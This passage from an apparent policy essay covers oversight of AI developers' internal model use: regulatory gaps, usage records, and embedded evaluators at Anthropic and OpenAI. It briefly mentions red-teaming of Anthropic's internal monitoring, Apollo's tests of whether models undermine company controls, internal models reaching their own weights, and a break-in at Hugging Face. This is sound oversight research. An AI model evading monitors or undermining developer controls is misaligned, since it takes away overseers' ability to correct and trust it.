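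Ansari considers this the most robust of the twenty mechanisms, though the second rater judged it and one other more cautiously. Only the provider can currently check the signature, so an outside inspector still has to trust the provider. A valid signature also does not show whether the tool call was harmful.

### What a customer record leaves out

The most serious gap is a developer's own use of its models. A company that runs its models in its own data centre has no customer to identify. If it rents compute, the provider's records show one very large customer and don't separate the agents that work for the public from those that work for the developer. Heim and colleagues wrote that no company should escape the rules by classing its use as internal. Sastry and colleagues thought that some risks could be worse inside a company, since a model there may have access to private code and even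 its own weights.

It is unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers models that developers use internally. Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market. On that reading, a developer could use a much stronger model for its own research for months without European regulators learning of it. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act does cover internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference.

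California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. It doesn't require them to report how many agents they run or how they divide their compute, so the state has little information with which to check those assessments.

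Usage limits can also push work to places where the original provider has no records. When Google capped Meta's use of Gemini, Meta moved some of the work to its own model, so Google's logs no longer covered it. Individual users who reach a limit can switch to an open-weight model or buy access from a reseller, but there is little public evidence of how many do. In 2025 Anthropic cited resold accounts as a reason for introducing weekly limits, so those limits can't have caused that reselling. A stronger incentive was probably that a flat monthly fee bought usage worth far more.

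Hardware changes hands in the same way. In 2026, start-ups looked for others to take their spare servers, which may have left some servers with tenants the original provider has never checked.

Inference is also easier to spread across sites than training, since a single rack can serve a large model. Ord expects more inference to happen outside the largest data centres, which would weaken customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls. Even inside a large data centre, the owner knows the developer, the developer knows the software company that buys tokens, and often only that company knows the user. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models from their main proposal, so it would have covered the developer but not the software company or its users.

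Closer monitoring of those people would greatly reduce their privacy. Ansari compares it to surveilling communications, because people's requests to an AI model contain their business plans, medical worries and private letters. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone for this reason. They also warn that a regulator's records would attract spies because they would reveal what the leading companies were doing.

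If small users are left alone, some dangerous small jobs will go unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to record only total usage for large customers, and to examine the content of requests only when there is specific evidence of harm. This would reveal thousands of agents running on one account, but would do little about a person with one dangerous question. Handling that person is more a job for the developer's classifiers than for the regulator.

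### Evaluators inside the companies

A provider's records can't show what a developer does with its own models, so someone has to check from inside the developer. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using earlier versions for months. Testing the final version of OpenAI's model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during development. Much of the risk also depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as whether the developer's monitors cover all of its agents.

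Early results suggest that this kind of access is useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 on the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

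In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, and gives compute as one example. Evaluators are meant to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

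METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question about internal use that no one could answer from customer records. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still describe in general terms what was missing.

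METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had little basis for such a judgement. The arrangement therefore gives the public an independent opinion, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The funder of SUMEX, by contrast, received usage figures for every project but depended on the centre to interpret them.

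OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular set of questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo people work at OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR plans to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

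Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He quotes a rule that Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unflattering.

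More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have proposed stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire may not fit these terms well. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI.

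### Whether evaluators get enough compute

Evaluators need compute as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources. The terms Mowshowitz quotes promise Apollo the compute it needs for independent tests in the first stage of its work but don't specify an amount.

The amount should be affordable even in a shortage. If each of Apollo's six people used $2,400 of AI a day, as the median OpenAI researcher does, four months would cost about $1.3 million at list prices. If they each used $23,000 a day, as OpenAI's top researchers do, the total would be about $12 million. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of that.

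Some tests would cost much more, because an evaluator with a small budget will underestimate a model whose abilities depend on how much inference it gets. OpenAI's agents used about $6.5 million of output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. An evaluator who had tried the same model with a few dozen agents for an afternoon might have concluded that it couldn't solve such problems. Evaluators can't repeat that effort for every dangerous ability, so they will have to choose a few and test each with a budget close to what a determined user could afford.

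Evaluators can't easily get this compute elsewhere. A public machine such as Isambard-AI could test open models, but a developer is unlikely to send the weights of its best unreleased model to an outside data centre. Evaluators therefore have to use the developer's chips, where their jobs compete with those of customers and the company's own researchers. Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need, but relying on the developer's chips makes full independence hard to achieve, even if everyone is honest. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, yet managers routinely turned down the team's requests. An evaluator would be safer with a contract that guaranteed a fixed number of chip-hours, a place in the queue and the right to publish how much of that compute it received.
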